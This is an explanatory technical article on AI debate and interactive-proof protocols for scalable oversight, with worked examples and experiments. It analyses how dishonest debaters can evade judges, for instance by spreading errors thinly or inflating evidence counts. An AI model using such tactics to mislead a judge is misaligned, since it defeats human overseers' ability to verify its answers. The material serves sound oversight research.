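The corrected definition also weakens the case for one way of making arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that the first version replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, this does not help an argument that needs every step to be right. An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. If each step is instead decided by a majority of three votes, and all three support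 it, ρ rises to 15, because Bob can spread his errors over pairs of votes within each step. His errors can be correlated even when the evidence is independent. This calculation is not from the paper.

Beth Barnes, commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, objected that the original definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but a proof with ten steps at each level needs stakes that rise tenfold every round. Barnes also doubted that the protocol solves the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, not just refusing to reward both.

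### What an honest Alice can earn

The main theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part. Completeness applies when Alice has a ρ-stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim in it. Against any Bob, however powerful, she then expects at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

Her strategy is to answer truthfully, always pick the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth, and say whether that probability is too high or too low.

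Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims. Irving points out in the comments that without this requirement, a debater could restate the problem in terms of polynomials, as in the single-prover proof for PSPACE, and so produce as much independent evidence as anyone wanted. The requirement rules this out if Alice cannot answer the resulting subclaims.

Suppose each claim in a tree of depth 4 rests on a majority of three subclaims, and the true answers to those three always agree. The tree has 3⁴ = 81 leaves. Here ρ is 1.5, and an honest Alice expects at least 1/1.5⁵ = 32/243, or about 0.132.

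If Bob is honest too, Alice earns exactly this amount in the opening and nothing afterwards. If the right answer is "yes" but Bob gives it a probability of 0, Alice loses the opening reward. Bob's best chance of escaping the consequences is then to retreat gradually, spreading his error as thinly as stability allows in each round while staying consistent with what he said before.

| Stage | Stake | Bob's error on the current claim | His error on each subclaim | Alice's expected reward |
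|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.132 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Round 4 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0.296 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.667 | 0.296 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Judge | 1 | 0.198 | – | 0.198 |

Bob's error shrinks by a third in each round, but the stake grows by half, so their product stays at 0.198. He loses that amount whether he starts telling the truth in round 4 or waits for the judge. The lie saved him only 0.132, so he would have done better to be honest.

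The stakes must rise, because if every stake were 1, Bob's opening lie would save him 1 point and the gradual retreat would lose him only 0.198 points.

Stability is essential too. Suppose Alice honestly defends a claim with four levels of ten necessary subclaims, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ = 1.5 per round. Bob can divide his error by ten at each level, so it has shrunk to 0.0001 when the judge sees it. Alice then earns 0.0001 instead of 0.132. Setting ρ to 10 would protect her, but it would reduce her guaranteed payoff to 0.00001.

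### Why a dishonest Alice earns little

The soundness part needs neither stability nor answerable subclaims. For every Alice and every error parameter η above zero, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

P[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob is a circuit whose size is on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The circuit may run Alice's strategy at each gate.

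The proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs probabilities for Bob that she cannot tell from the truth. A test is a small program that takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. It may run Alice's strategy. We apply each test to many questions, once with the true answers and once with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test, the average outputs in the two cases differ by less than δ.

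Bob's circuit starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. If some test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, the construction shifts them in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this until no test succeeds. This step-by-step correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits the number of steps to an amount that depends on q and δ but not on Alice's size. The finished circuit applies all the corrections in order.

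Alice's reward in any round is one of these tests, because a small program can compute it by running her. The proof uses this fact twice.

- If we replace the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities with the true ones, her average reward for the round changes by less than δ.
- With the true answers, her reward depends only on whether she can tell in which direction Bob's probability from the previous round was wrong. That is also a test, so it earns her less than δ.

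She therefore earns less than 2δ per round on average. In the opening, the draw from Bob's probability matches her answer about as often as the truth does, which gives the first term of the bound. Setting δ to roughly η/(2d) keeps the total from the other rounds within η.

In the factoring example, if Alice has no way to locate the factor, a Bob who assigns 90% to every interval passes all the tests. If she has a method that does better than chance, a test can use it to detect the difference, and the construction then builds that method into Bob's probabilities.

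Nobody can carry out this construction for hard questions, because every correction uses the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The theorem proves only that a small Bob exists, so training would have to find him some other way. The number of subclaims, q, also has to stay low, because the factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The factor grows this fast because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers.

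### Right on average

Soundness holds on average over the questions, not for each one. Suppose the right answer to nine questions in ten is "yes", and neither debater can tell which are the exceptions. Alice always says "yes", and Bob always gives it a probability of 90%. With the numbers from the majority example, she earns 0.9 × 0.132 = 0.119 in the opening of every debate, including those where her answer is wrong. Her average payoff matches her accuracy, but we can't tell from her payoff in a single debate whether she was right.

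Completeness is stronger because it holds for each question that has a suitable decomposition, averaging only over the random draws in the debate. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol whose soundness also holds for each question.

A second theorem covers Stackelberg equilibria with Alice as the leader. Suppose that suitable decompositions exist for all but a small enough fraction of the questions, η is ε/ρ^(d+1), and each debater's payoff falls short of the best available by less than ε/ρ^(d+1). In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

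The proof compares Alice's payoff when she gives wrong answers with her payoff from the honest strategy. If she is wrong on a fraction γ of the questions, a good Bob limits her payoff to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The honest strategy would earn her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where 2ε allows for the questions without a suitable decomposition. Lying therefore loses her roughly γ/ρ^(d+1), and in equilibrium this loss must be small. The limit on γ is 5ε, the sum of 2ε for the questions without a suitable decomposition, ε for η and 2ε for the debaters' imperfect play.

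In the majority example with an error parameter ε of 0.05, Alice is right on more than 75% of the questions. Then η is 0.05 × 0.132, or about 0.0066, and Bob's circuit has a size on the order of

3 × 2⁹ × 4²/0.0066² × n ≈ 6 × 10⁸ × n,

ignoring constants. To guarantee 99% accuracy instead, ε has to be 0.002, which makes the circuit 625 times larger.

A judge could check all 81 leaves of this tree with far less computation than Bob's bound, so the example illustrates the bound but doesn't show when the protocol would be useful. Each extra level triples the number of leaves. Going from four levels to five multiplies Bob's bound by about 3.5, but in a deep tree an extra level multiplies it by only a little more than 2.25, the square of ρ. Even without the factor n, the number of leaves doesn't exceed the bound until the tree has about 80 levels. Nobody has shown that Bob must be this large,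 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small he could be.

### The protocol as a causal game

The published diagram of this protocol is not a causal game, but the rules imply the following nodes for one round.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of Bob's error | decision by Alice | question, current claim, Bob's earlier probability |
| Subclaims | decision by Alice | question, current claim, Bob's earlier probability |
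| Bob's new probabilities | decision by Bob | question, current claim, his earlier probability, subclaims |
| Drawn answers | chance | Bob's new probabilities |
| Rewards for the round | utility, one per debater | direction, Bob's earlier probability, subclaims, drawn answers |
| Next subclaim | decision by Alice | everything above except the rewards |

After the last round, a judgement node replaces the drawn answers. Most paths from a statement to a reward bypass this node, whereas in the debate diagram of Everitt and colleagues they all pass through the user's judgement. Bob's probabilities affect his reward through the draw in the same round and through the comparison in the next, both without human involvement. The graph therefore allows an incentive for Bob to make his later probabilities agree with his earlier ones, whether or not either are true. Bob does this in the gradual retreat.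 The growth of the stakes makes this unprofitable, but that growth is a parameter of the utility nodes and does not appear in the graph.

The table also has no information link from Alice's statement of direction to Bob's new probabilities. Adding one would not help the Bob in the proof, because he can already compute what she said by running her strategy on the same inputs.

Bob can do this because Alice commits to her policy first. The order of statements doesn't show this, since in each round Alice speaks, Bob gives his probabilities, and Alice speaks again. The arrows between the debaters' decision-rule nodes represent the order of commitment. If each debater simply plays a best response, arrows run in both directions between Alice's nodes and Bob's. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) represents commitment by intervening on the leader's decision-rule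 nodes. Fixing Alice's policy in this way removes the arrows from Bob's decision-rule nodes to hers but keeps those from hers to his. Repeating this for each policy she could choose, and letting Bob respond each time, shows which commitment is best for her.

Both halves of the theorem suit an order in which Alice commits first. An honest Alice does well against every Bob, so she loses nothing by committing first. Bob's probabilities, however, are designed for one particular Alice. If he had to commit first, she could search them for claims on which he is wrong, and the theorem would not limit her gain. The arrows between the statements would be the same whichever player committed first.

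Mishra and colleagues also allow an intervention to be visible to some agents and hidden from others. If a developer replaces Alice with a new version after Bob has settled on his policy, and Bob does not adapt, the new Alice may be able to distinguish his probabilities from the truth even if the old one could not. In that case, the soundness bound no longer applies.

The limits on computing power also apply at the decision-rule nodes. Alice's policy comes from a set of strategies, and Bob's comes from circuits of limited size that can call strategies in that set. The theorem therefore measures Bob's effort relative to Alice's and doesn't require either to solve the original problem within a fixed time.

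This relative measure depends on Bob's access to what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob does not. In causal terms, the location of the factor would be a chance node with an information link to Alice's decisions but not to Bob's. She could then always pick an interval without a factor and say that 90% is too low, earning 0.1 times the stake. Irving replied that the paper assumes both debaters share the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He expects that Alice could not hide things from a similar Bob who can examine her reasoning or context, but that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot counter.

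## Sensitivity debate: a fixed honest strategy for each side

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs a different strategy for every Alice and access to what she knows. In 2026, Li and colleagues published fractional block sensitivity debate, a protocol that gives him a single strategy for every Alice. Bob examines how Alice's argument fits together rather than estimating probabilities. He then either shows that the argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims or picks one subclaim at random to pursue. Fractional block sensitivity is the measure of this dependence. The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those with stable decompositions.

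### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a depth d, a limit ρ on sensitivity, and a rule that combines the answers to q subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. Alice first answers the question. Each of the d rounds then goes as follows.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and says which are true and which are false. Under the rule, these answers must produce the answer she is already defending, or she loses.
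2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The next round is about that subclaim, and Alice must defend the answer she gave for it.

After the last round, the judge answers the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

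The combining rule can also reject a decomposition, in which case Alice loses. If it accepts one, correct answers to the subclaims must yield the correct answer to the claim, and a person must be able to see this easily. Otherwise Alice could support a false claim with 99 true but irrelevant statements.

### Two linear programs

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers reverses the result. If she is defending a false claim, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all makes the result correct. Bob doesn't know which block this is, so he needs a way of drawing subclaims that has a good chance of picking one from any given sensitive block.

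Suppose a drug counts as effective if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three analyses are favourable. Alice says all four subclaims are true. The sensitive blocks are the sets of subclaims that contain the data subclaim or at least two of the analyses.

Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can place on the sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1:

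maximize Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1.

A weight of 1 on the data subclaim alone and 1/2 on each of the three pairs of analyses gives a total of 2.5. Each analysis belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that allowing only weights of 0 and 1 gives ordinary block sensitivity, which is 2 here.

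This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual. In this case the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimize Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1.

A weight of 1 on the data and 1/2 on each analysis satisfies every constraint and again totals 2.5. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. The two programs always have the same optimum, so the sensitivity of this argument is 2.5.

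Bob gets his probabilities by dividing the dual weights by their total, 2.5. He draws the data subclaim with probability 0.4 and each analysis with probability 0.2. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, so he draws a false subclaim at least 40% of the time. If he chose evenly among the four subclaims, he would catch false data only 25% of the time.

Bob cannot guarantee more than a 40% chance of drawing a false subclaim. Suppose that with probability 0.4 only the data subclaim is false, and that for each pair of analyses, there is a probability of 0.2 that only those two are false. Each subclaim is then false with probability 0.4, whichever one he draws. In general, the best guarantee in one round is 1 divided by the sensitivity. The same number limits how thinly Alice can spread her lies across subclaims and is also the stability parameter of prover-estimator debate, where it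 limits how thinly Bob can spread his errors.

Equal weights are enough for the ε-robust computations of Chen and colleagues, a special case in which every sensitive block contains more than a fraction ε of the answers. Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity in this case is at most on the order of 1/ε.

The dual has one constraint for each sensitive block, so with q subclaims it can have up to 2^q − 1 constraints. Symmetry reduces the calculation to a single division for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule, even finding one sensitive block can be hard. Bob's strategy is therefore practical only if q is small or the rule is simple.

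### Sixty-six papers out of 99

In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI agent carries out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The claim counts as true if most published papers in the area are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers meet both conditions, which would be 66 out of 99.

If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are false. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 solves the dual, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and it is false with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4.

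Suppose the debate has three levels with 99 subclaims at each step and ρ = 4. Bob has to hit a false subclaim three times in a row, so he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. After 190 debates, the chance that he has never caught it is at most (63/64)¹⁹⁰, or about 5%.

The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The table compares three ways of checking it, assuming Alice can answer any claim in the tree directly.

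| Method | Questions to people | Answers Alice must give | Chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every leaf | 970,299 | 0 | 100% |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | 1 | about 980,000 | 100% |
| 190 sensitivity debates | 190 | 56,430 | 95% |

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false paper would overturn it, so the sensitivity is 50 and Bob objects. With ρ = 4, the smallest number she can claim is 66, since 65 gives a sensitivity of 65/16, or 4.06.

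Bob can also object to the factoring argument from prover-estimator debate, in which Alice says that none of ten intervals contains a factor. All ten subclaims have to be true, so the sensitivity is 10, which is over the limit. If the limit were 10 or more, Bob would have to guess which interval contains a factor, with a one-in-ten chance of being right in each round. The protocol rules out arguments in which a single flaw could be too hard to find, including honest arguments, but it does not help Bob find the flaw.

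### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their theorems establish something slightly weaker.

Alice's side of the claim holds exactly when the question has a tree whose steps all have sensitivity at most ρ, and she can produce that tree and answer every claim in it. If she does so truthfully, she wins with probability 1 whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better.

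This assumes that Bob cannot object falsely. The published rules leave the sensitivity calculation to him, so the judge needs a way to check an objection. Bob could list sensitive blocks with weights that satisfy the first program and total more than ρ. The judge would run the combining rule once for each block and add up the weights. A standard fact about linear programs implies that Bob never needs to list more than q blocks.

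On questions without a suitable tree, a debater can do better by lying. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, so the claim is true, and the debate has one level. If Alice says 50, Bob objects and she loses. If she falsely adds 16 papers to reach 66, her argument passes the check, and Bob draws one of the 16 only 24% of the time. She wins the other 76% of debates with a correct answer and a dishonest argument. If she has to win 20 debates in a row, her chance falls below half a percent, which is still higher than if she argued honestly.

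Bob's fixed strategy needs repeated debates because, if Alice's answer is false, a single debate is only guaranteed to catch her with probability ρ^−d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar may win 63 debates out of 64, far more than the 2023 definition of soundness allows, which is less than half. The strategy is also not dominant in a single debate. If Bob knows that a certain paper is fraudulent, he does better by choosing it than by drawing at random.

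The judge should hold many debates and accept Alice's answer only if she wins all of them. A majority vote would make matters worse, since a liar who wins 63 out of 64 debates would almost always win the majority. An honest Alice never loses a debate, so the judge will still always accept her answer. A liar's chance of being accepted falls below one half after 45 debates and to about 5% after 190. Li and colleagues show that on the order of ρ^d log n debates make this chance smaller than 1 divided by a polynomial in n, the length of the question.

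If Bob's fixed strategy wins 95% of the time against every false answer, no other strategy can improve his win rate by more than five percentage points, so honesty is approximately dominant for him when Alice's answer is false. This can fail when Alice gives the right answer but makes a mistake in a subclaim. Bob may miss the mistake if he draws at random, but if he recognises it, he can pursue it and win, which leads the judge to reject a correct answer.

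Requiring Alice to win every debate also leaves no room for error by the judge. If the judge wrongly contradicted her in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would win all 190 only 15% of the time.

Even so, the guarantee is stronger than the soundness of prover-estimator debate, because it applies to each question and not just on average.

### How many questions are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on a given tree if human judgement is a black box. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, show it the whole tree, and count every question it asks the oracle. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, a checker that errs with probability at most ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions.

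The proof uses the probability that the checker asks about each leaf. However the checker distributes its questions, every step has a sensitive block that receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of them. Choosing such a block at each level gives a set of leaves that receives at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of the questions. Reversing the human answers to exactly those leaves changes the correct answer to the main question. The checker can notice the change only by asking about one of those leaves, and the probability that it does so with m questions is at most m/ρ^d.

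Suppose the answers split 66 to 33 at every step of the three-level tree. The sensitivity is then 66/17 throughout, and its cube is about 58.5. A checker with a 5% error rate needs at least 53 questions. With the exact sensitivity instead of the rounded value of 4, the protocol needs 174 debates with one question to the judge in each, which is about three times the lower bound.

The bound counts questions from Bob and the judge together, so it does not conflict with protocols in which the judge asks very few questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks one question, but Bob may have to work through every leaf to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits, but they gave the debaters unlimited power and did not count their work.

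The theorem also assumes a fixed tree. A different argument for the same answer might have fewer levels or lower sensitivity and need fewer questions. The leaves must also contain different questions, because if they all contained the same one, a single query would settle the debate.

The most important assumption is that the judge is a black box, where any answer can change while all the others stay the same. This doesn't hold for two papers that use the same faulty data, because they are likely to fail together and checking one reveals something about the other. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the assumption, but they think it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods of the single-prover theorem for PSPACE to human judgement. The bound doesn't apply to the low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues, because the oracles' algebraic structure makes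 their answers depend on one another. Bob's fixed strategy doesn't use his own ability to solve the problems that Alice can solve, and Li and colleagues also ask whether he could do better by using it.

### One new option in the causal game

The rules imply the following nodes for a round of sensitivity debate, together with the verdict and rewards at the end.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
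| Subclaims and answers | decision by Alice | question, earlier rounds |
| Object, or choose a subclaim | decision by Bob | question, earlier rounds, Alice's subclaims and answers |
| Verdict | chance | question, all statements |
| Rewards | utility, one per debater | verdict |

If the words "object, or" are removed, the table describes ordinary recursive debate. Hammond and colleagues (2021) treat the list of options at a decision as part of a model's parameters rather than its graph. In the debate diagram of Everitt and colleagues, every statement already has an arrow to the judgement. Giving Bob the right to object therefore changes no arrows at this level of detail.

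Sensitivity debate does change what a Bob with limited knowledge can guarantee. In ordinary recursive debate, Alice can say that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her and lie about only one. If Bob cannot tell which, he picks one of the 50 at random and catches her with probability 1/50 in each round. Over three rounds, he catches her in one debate in 125,000, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 374,000 debates instead of 190. If all q subclaims have to be true, his chance is 1/q^d, the figure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for random choices in ordinary recursive debate. A Bob who can always recognise the false subclaim doesn't need to object.

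A more detailed graph shows a difference if the sensitivity check has its own node between Alice's answers and the verdict. This creates a path to her reward that doesn't pass through human judgement. The graph then admits an incentive for Alice to make her argument less sensitive, either by finding more evidence or by overstating what she has, as when she reports 50 papers as 66. Which of these benefits her depends on the parameters, including ρ and the number of debates.

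The bigger change from prover-estimator debate is in the decision-rule nodes. That protocol's soundness proof requires Bob's policy to depend on Alice's, whereas in sensitivity debate Bob needs only the information link from her answers. A developer could fix Bob's policy first and then replace Alice with a stronger system, and the 1/64 bound would still hold. It would also hold if Alice remembered all earlier debates, because the theorem covers every strategy she could use.

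However, Bob's random draw must have no link to Alice's answers. If she could predict which paper he would draw, she would tell the truth about that one and lie about the others.

Bob's fixed strategy requires no knowledge of the subject, so a short program could carry it out if the combining rule is simple. If one did, Bob's decisions would become chance nodes and Alice would be the only player. A capable Bob can still do better by going straight to a flaw he recognises, but the theorem does not measure that advantage.

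## Neural interactive proofs: a valid proof system written as an equilibrium

The protocols described so far fix the judge's rule in advance, so only the debaters choose strategies. In a neural interactive proof, the judge is also a player, a neural network that learns how to question a stronger network and when to believe it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) matches valid proof systems with the equilibria of a game.

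### The judge as a player

The idea builds on prover-verifier games, which Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Alice, the prover, sends one message arguing that the answer is "yes", whether or not that is true. The judge, or verifier, reads the question and the message and gives a probability v that the answer is "yes". Alice tries to minimize −log v, and the judge tries to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Their interests agree when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

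No published causal graph of this game exists, but the rules imply one. The judgement becomes a decision node, and the judge gets a utility node. Because the judge's loss depends on whether the judgement is correct, the graph also needs a node for the true answer, which the debate diagram of Everitt and colleagues lacks. This node has an arrow to the judge's utility but not to the judge's decision.

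Anil and colleagues considered eight orders in which Alice chooses a strategy, the judge chooses a strategy and the question appears. An equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound judge in only two of them, and in both the judge commits to a strategy first.

If the judge sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can adopt a rule that answers that question correctly and ignores Alice. If Alice commits first, she does best by revealing nothing. Suppose two questions are equally likely, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If her messages show which question was asked, the judge gives her false claim a probability of 0, and her loss is infinite. If she sends the same message for both, the judge can do no better than v = 1/2, and her loss is one bit.

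If the judge and Alice choose at the same time, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a game in which the judge ignores Alice. The earlier debate about whether 91 is prime has a similar problem, though this step is not published. Suppose both debaters submit the long falsehood and the judge rewards length. Even a judge who wants the right verdict gains nothing by checking, because both statements claim that 91 is prime. A debater who switched to the truth would lose. Nobody gains by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A judge who commits first would choose to check, because both debaters lie if the judge rewards length and tell the truth if the judge checks.

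Soundness requires a single judge strategy that withstands every possible Alice, so the judge has to lead. In prover-estimator debate, Alice leads instead, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy for a particular Alice.

### Average errors and worst-case errors

Anil and colleagues assume that some deterministic judge strategy makes no errors. This is a strong assumption, because every problem with a perfectly sound interactive proof is in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that without this assumption, an equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Their example of an invalid equilibrium is not an equilibrium, because Alice could do better by changing her strategy, but a simpler example supports the same conclusion.

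Suppose 10% of programs are correct, 80% have a common bug and 10% have a rare bug. The judge can reject only programs with the common bug, reject only programs with the rare bug, accept everything or reject everything, and it can choose among these rules at random. If it tosses a coin between the two bug checks, it always accepts correct programs and accepts each faulty one half the time. Repeating this test would separate correct programs from faulty ones. But the judge's average loss is lowest if it tosses a coin between rejecting only the common bug and rejecting everything. It then accepts correct programs and programs with the rare bug equally often, so repeating the test would not separate them.

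Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace average losses with worst-case losses. Let ε_c be the highest probability, over all questions whose answer is "yes", that the judge rejects Alice's claim. Let ε_s be the highest probability, over all questions whose answer is "no", that the judge accepts it. A proof system is valid if

ε_c + ε_s < 1,

where ε_s must hold for every prover who might replace Alice. In the earlier notation, this means that c is greater than s, without requiring one half to lie between them.

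In the main game, nip, Alice and the judge exchange messages over several rounds. The judge's loss is ε_c + ε_s, and Alice's is ε_c − ε_s, so she benefits whenever the judge accepts a claim, whether it is true or false.

### The correspondence theorem

The theorem applies to problems that have at least one valid proof system. For these problems, a pair of strategies in the nip game is a valid interactive proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the judge as leader.

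The equilibrium is approximate, with large tolerances. Let m be the lowest total error, ε_c + ε_s, of any valid system. Alice's strategy counts as near-best if its loss is within 1 − m of the lowest she could achieve. The judge's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error the judge can guarantee against every near-best Alice. The judge's strategy is therefore near-best if it keeps the total error below 1, which is also the threshold in the definition of validity.

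To show that a valid system is an equilibrium, suppose instead that Alice could reduce her loss by at least 1 − m. Call the errors after her change ε_c′ and ε_s′. Then

ε_c − ε_s ≥ ε_c′ − ε_s′ + (1 − m).

Since ε_s is the most that any prover can achieve, ε_s ≥ ε_s′. Adding 2ε_s to the left and 2ε_s′ to the right gives

ε_c + ε_s ≥ ε_c′ + ε_s′ + (1 − m) ≥ m + (1 − m) = 1,

which contradicts validity.

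For the other direction, we start from an equilibrium. We keep Alice's behaviour on true claims but give her the most convincing possible lie for every false one. This change cannot increase her loss, so her strategy is still near-best. The judge keeps the total error below 1 against every near-best Alice, including this one, so the system is valid against the best liar.

The published proof that valid systems are equilibria covers only Alice's strategy, and the judge's strategy is not always near-best. Suppose m is 0.1, and the judge never rejects an honest Alice but accepts false claims up to half the time. This system is valid, with a total error of 0.5. Now suppose Alice lies as well as she can but fails to defend true claims 80% of the time. Her loss is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, compared with a best possible loss of −0.5. The difference of 0.8 is less than 0.9, so she still counts as near-best,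 but the total error is now 1.3, so the judge is not near-best by the paper's definition.

This gap matters little for training, where the aim is to reach an equilibrium and know that it is valid. Exact equilibria are valid even without tolerances. If Alice responds optimally, the judge's best commitment is the one with the lowest total error, m, which is below 1 by assumption. Exact equilibria are therefore the valid systems with the lowest total error, although many valid systems are not exact equilibria.

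Two further theorems extend the result. The first covers two provers who share a loss and cannot communicate during the questioning. Valid systems then correspond to approximate *correlated* Stackelberg equilibria led by the judge, in which the provers may agree beforehand on a plan and a shared source of randomness. The second covers zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing to the judge except the answer, and it holds in only one direction. If the problem has a valid zero-knowledge system, every approximate equilibrium in which the judge commits first and the prover next is such a system.

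### Debate in the same framework

Hammond and Adam-Day model debate with two provers who each declare an answer and then take turns with the judge sending messages. Each debater's loss is minus the probability that the judge picks its answer. The judge's loss is minus the probability that the answer it picks is correct. The debaters are still opponents, but the judge now benefits from a correct verdict.

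The table compares the protocols. The complexity classes assume that the provers have unlimited computing power and the judge has polynomial time.

| Protocol | How it works | Class | Equilibria and valid systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | one prover sends one message | NP | match if a perfect deterministic judge exists |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | a helpful or an unhelpful prover, chosen at random, shows the judge one feature of the input | MA | no theorem given |
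| Debate | two opposed provers, many rounds | PSPACE | no theorem given |
| nip | one prover, many rounds | PSPACE | match, with the tolerances above |
| nip with two provers | the provers share a loss but cannot communicate | NEXP | match for correlated equilibria |
| Zero-knowledge nip | adds a judge that tries to extract extra knowledge and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation without the prover | PSPACE | equilibria are valid |

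The PSPACE entry for debate comes from the theorem of Irving and colleagues, which assumes that the judge's algorithm is fixed. The theorem does not show that a judge who learns alongside the debaters will arrive at a suitable algorithm. The example of 91 shows that the judge and debaters can settle on a bad rule when none of them commits first.

### Experiments with learned judges

Anil and colleagues tested their game on 10 × 10 images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. Alice argues that the plus is blue and tells the judge, who can see only part of the image, where to look. They then froze the trained judge and gave Alice more resources. When Alice trained further, the judge still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. When an optimizer searched directly for convincing messages, the judge rejected 99% of false claims. A judge that had trained with an always-helpful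 Alice rejected none. These figures come from the best of four training runs. The tables label the rejection rates "precision", but a judge who accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero, so they must be specificity, the term used in the captions.

In 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day compared the protocols on two tasks. In one, small neural networks had to determine whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels. The judge's network was too shallow to solve every case alone. With nip, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while the 2021 game, debate and two-prover nip did not improve its performance. The task suits nip because the judge can pick a point in one graph and query the prover for its counterpart in the other.

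The other task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The data contained 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and both trained for eight rounds on conversations that had earned them a reward. Every protocol did somewhat better than a judge trained alone. The one-prover and two-prover versions of nip improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

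Since the theorems concern worst-case errors, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test question ten times and counted the questions the judge got wrong all ten times. Most protocols did much better than the lone judge on this measure, and two-prover nip did best. In debate, the judge rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect this is because one debater needs to show only a single bug, while the other has to defend every line. When they replaced some of the judge's training verdicts with the correct answers, all protocols improved in the worst case, and debate did particularly well. But the lone judge's average accuracy also rose greatly, so some of its earlier disadvantage came from the training method.

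The experiments did not search for worst-case questions or compute Stackelberg equilibria, so they test the protocols more than the theorem. In principle, training could add an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the players do worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria then match those of the original game if the judge commits first and Alice commits before the adversary.

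Later work with language models found that training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics in a game where the prover has to find the answer and make it checkable. The model solved 22.3% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for one trained only to be correct. They report a smaller loss, from 80% to 60%, in a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. To prevent this loss, Kim and Lee had one model solve each problem and trained another to rewrite the solution in checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

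Kim and Lee also prove that the equilibria led by the judge are exactly those with a sound judge and a translator that keeps the solver's answers and presents the correct ones convincingly. Their proof assumes that the judge could choose to classify every solution perfectly, in which case it would not need the translator's help.

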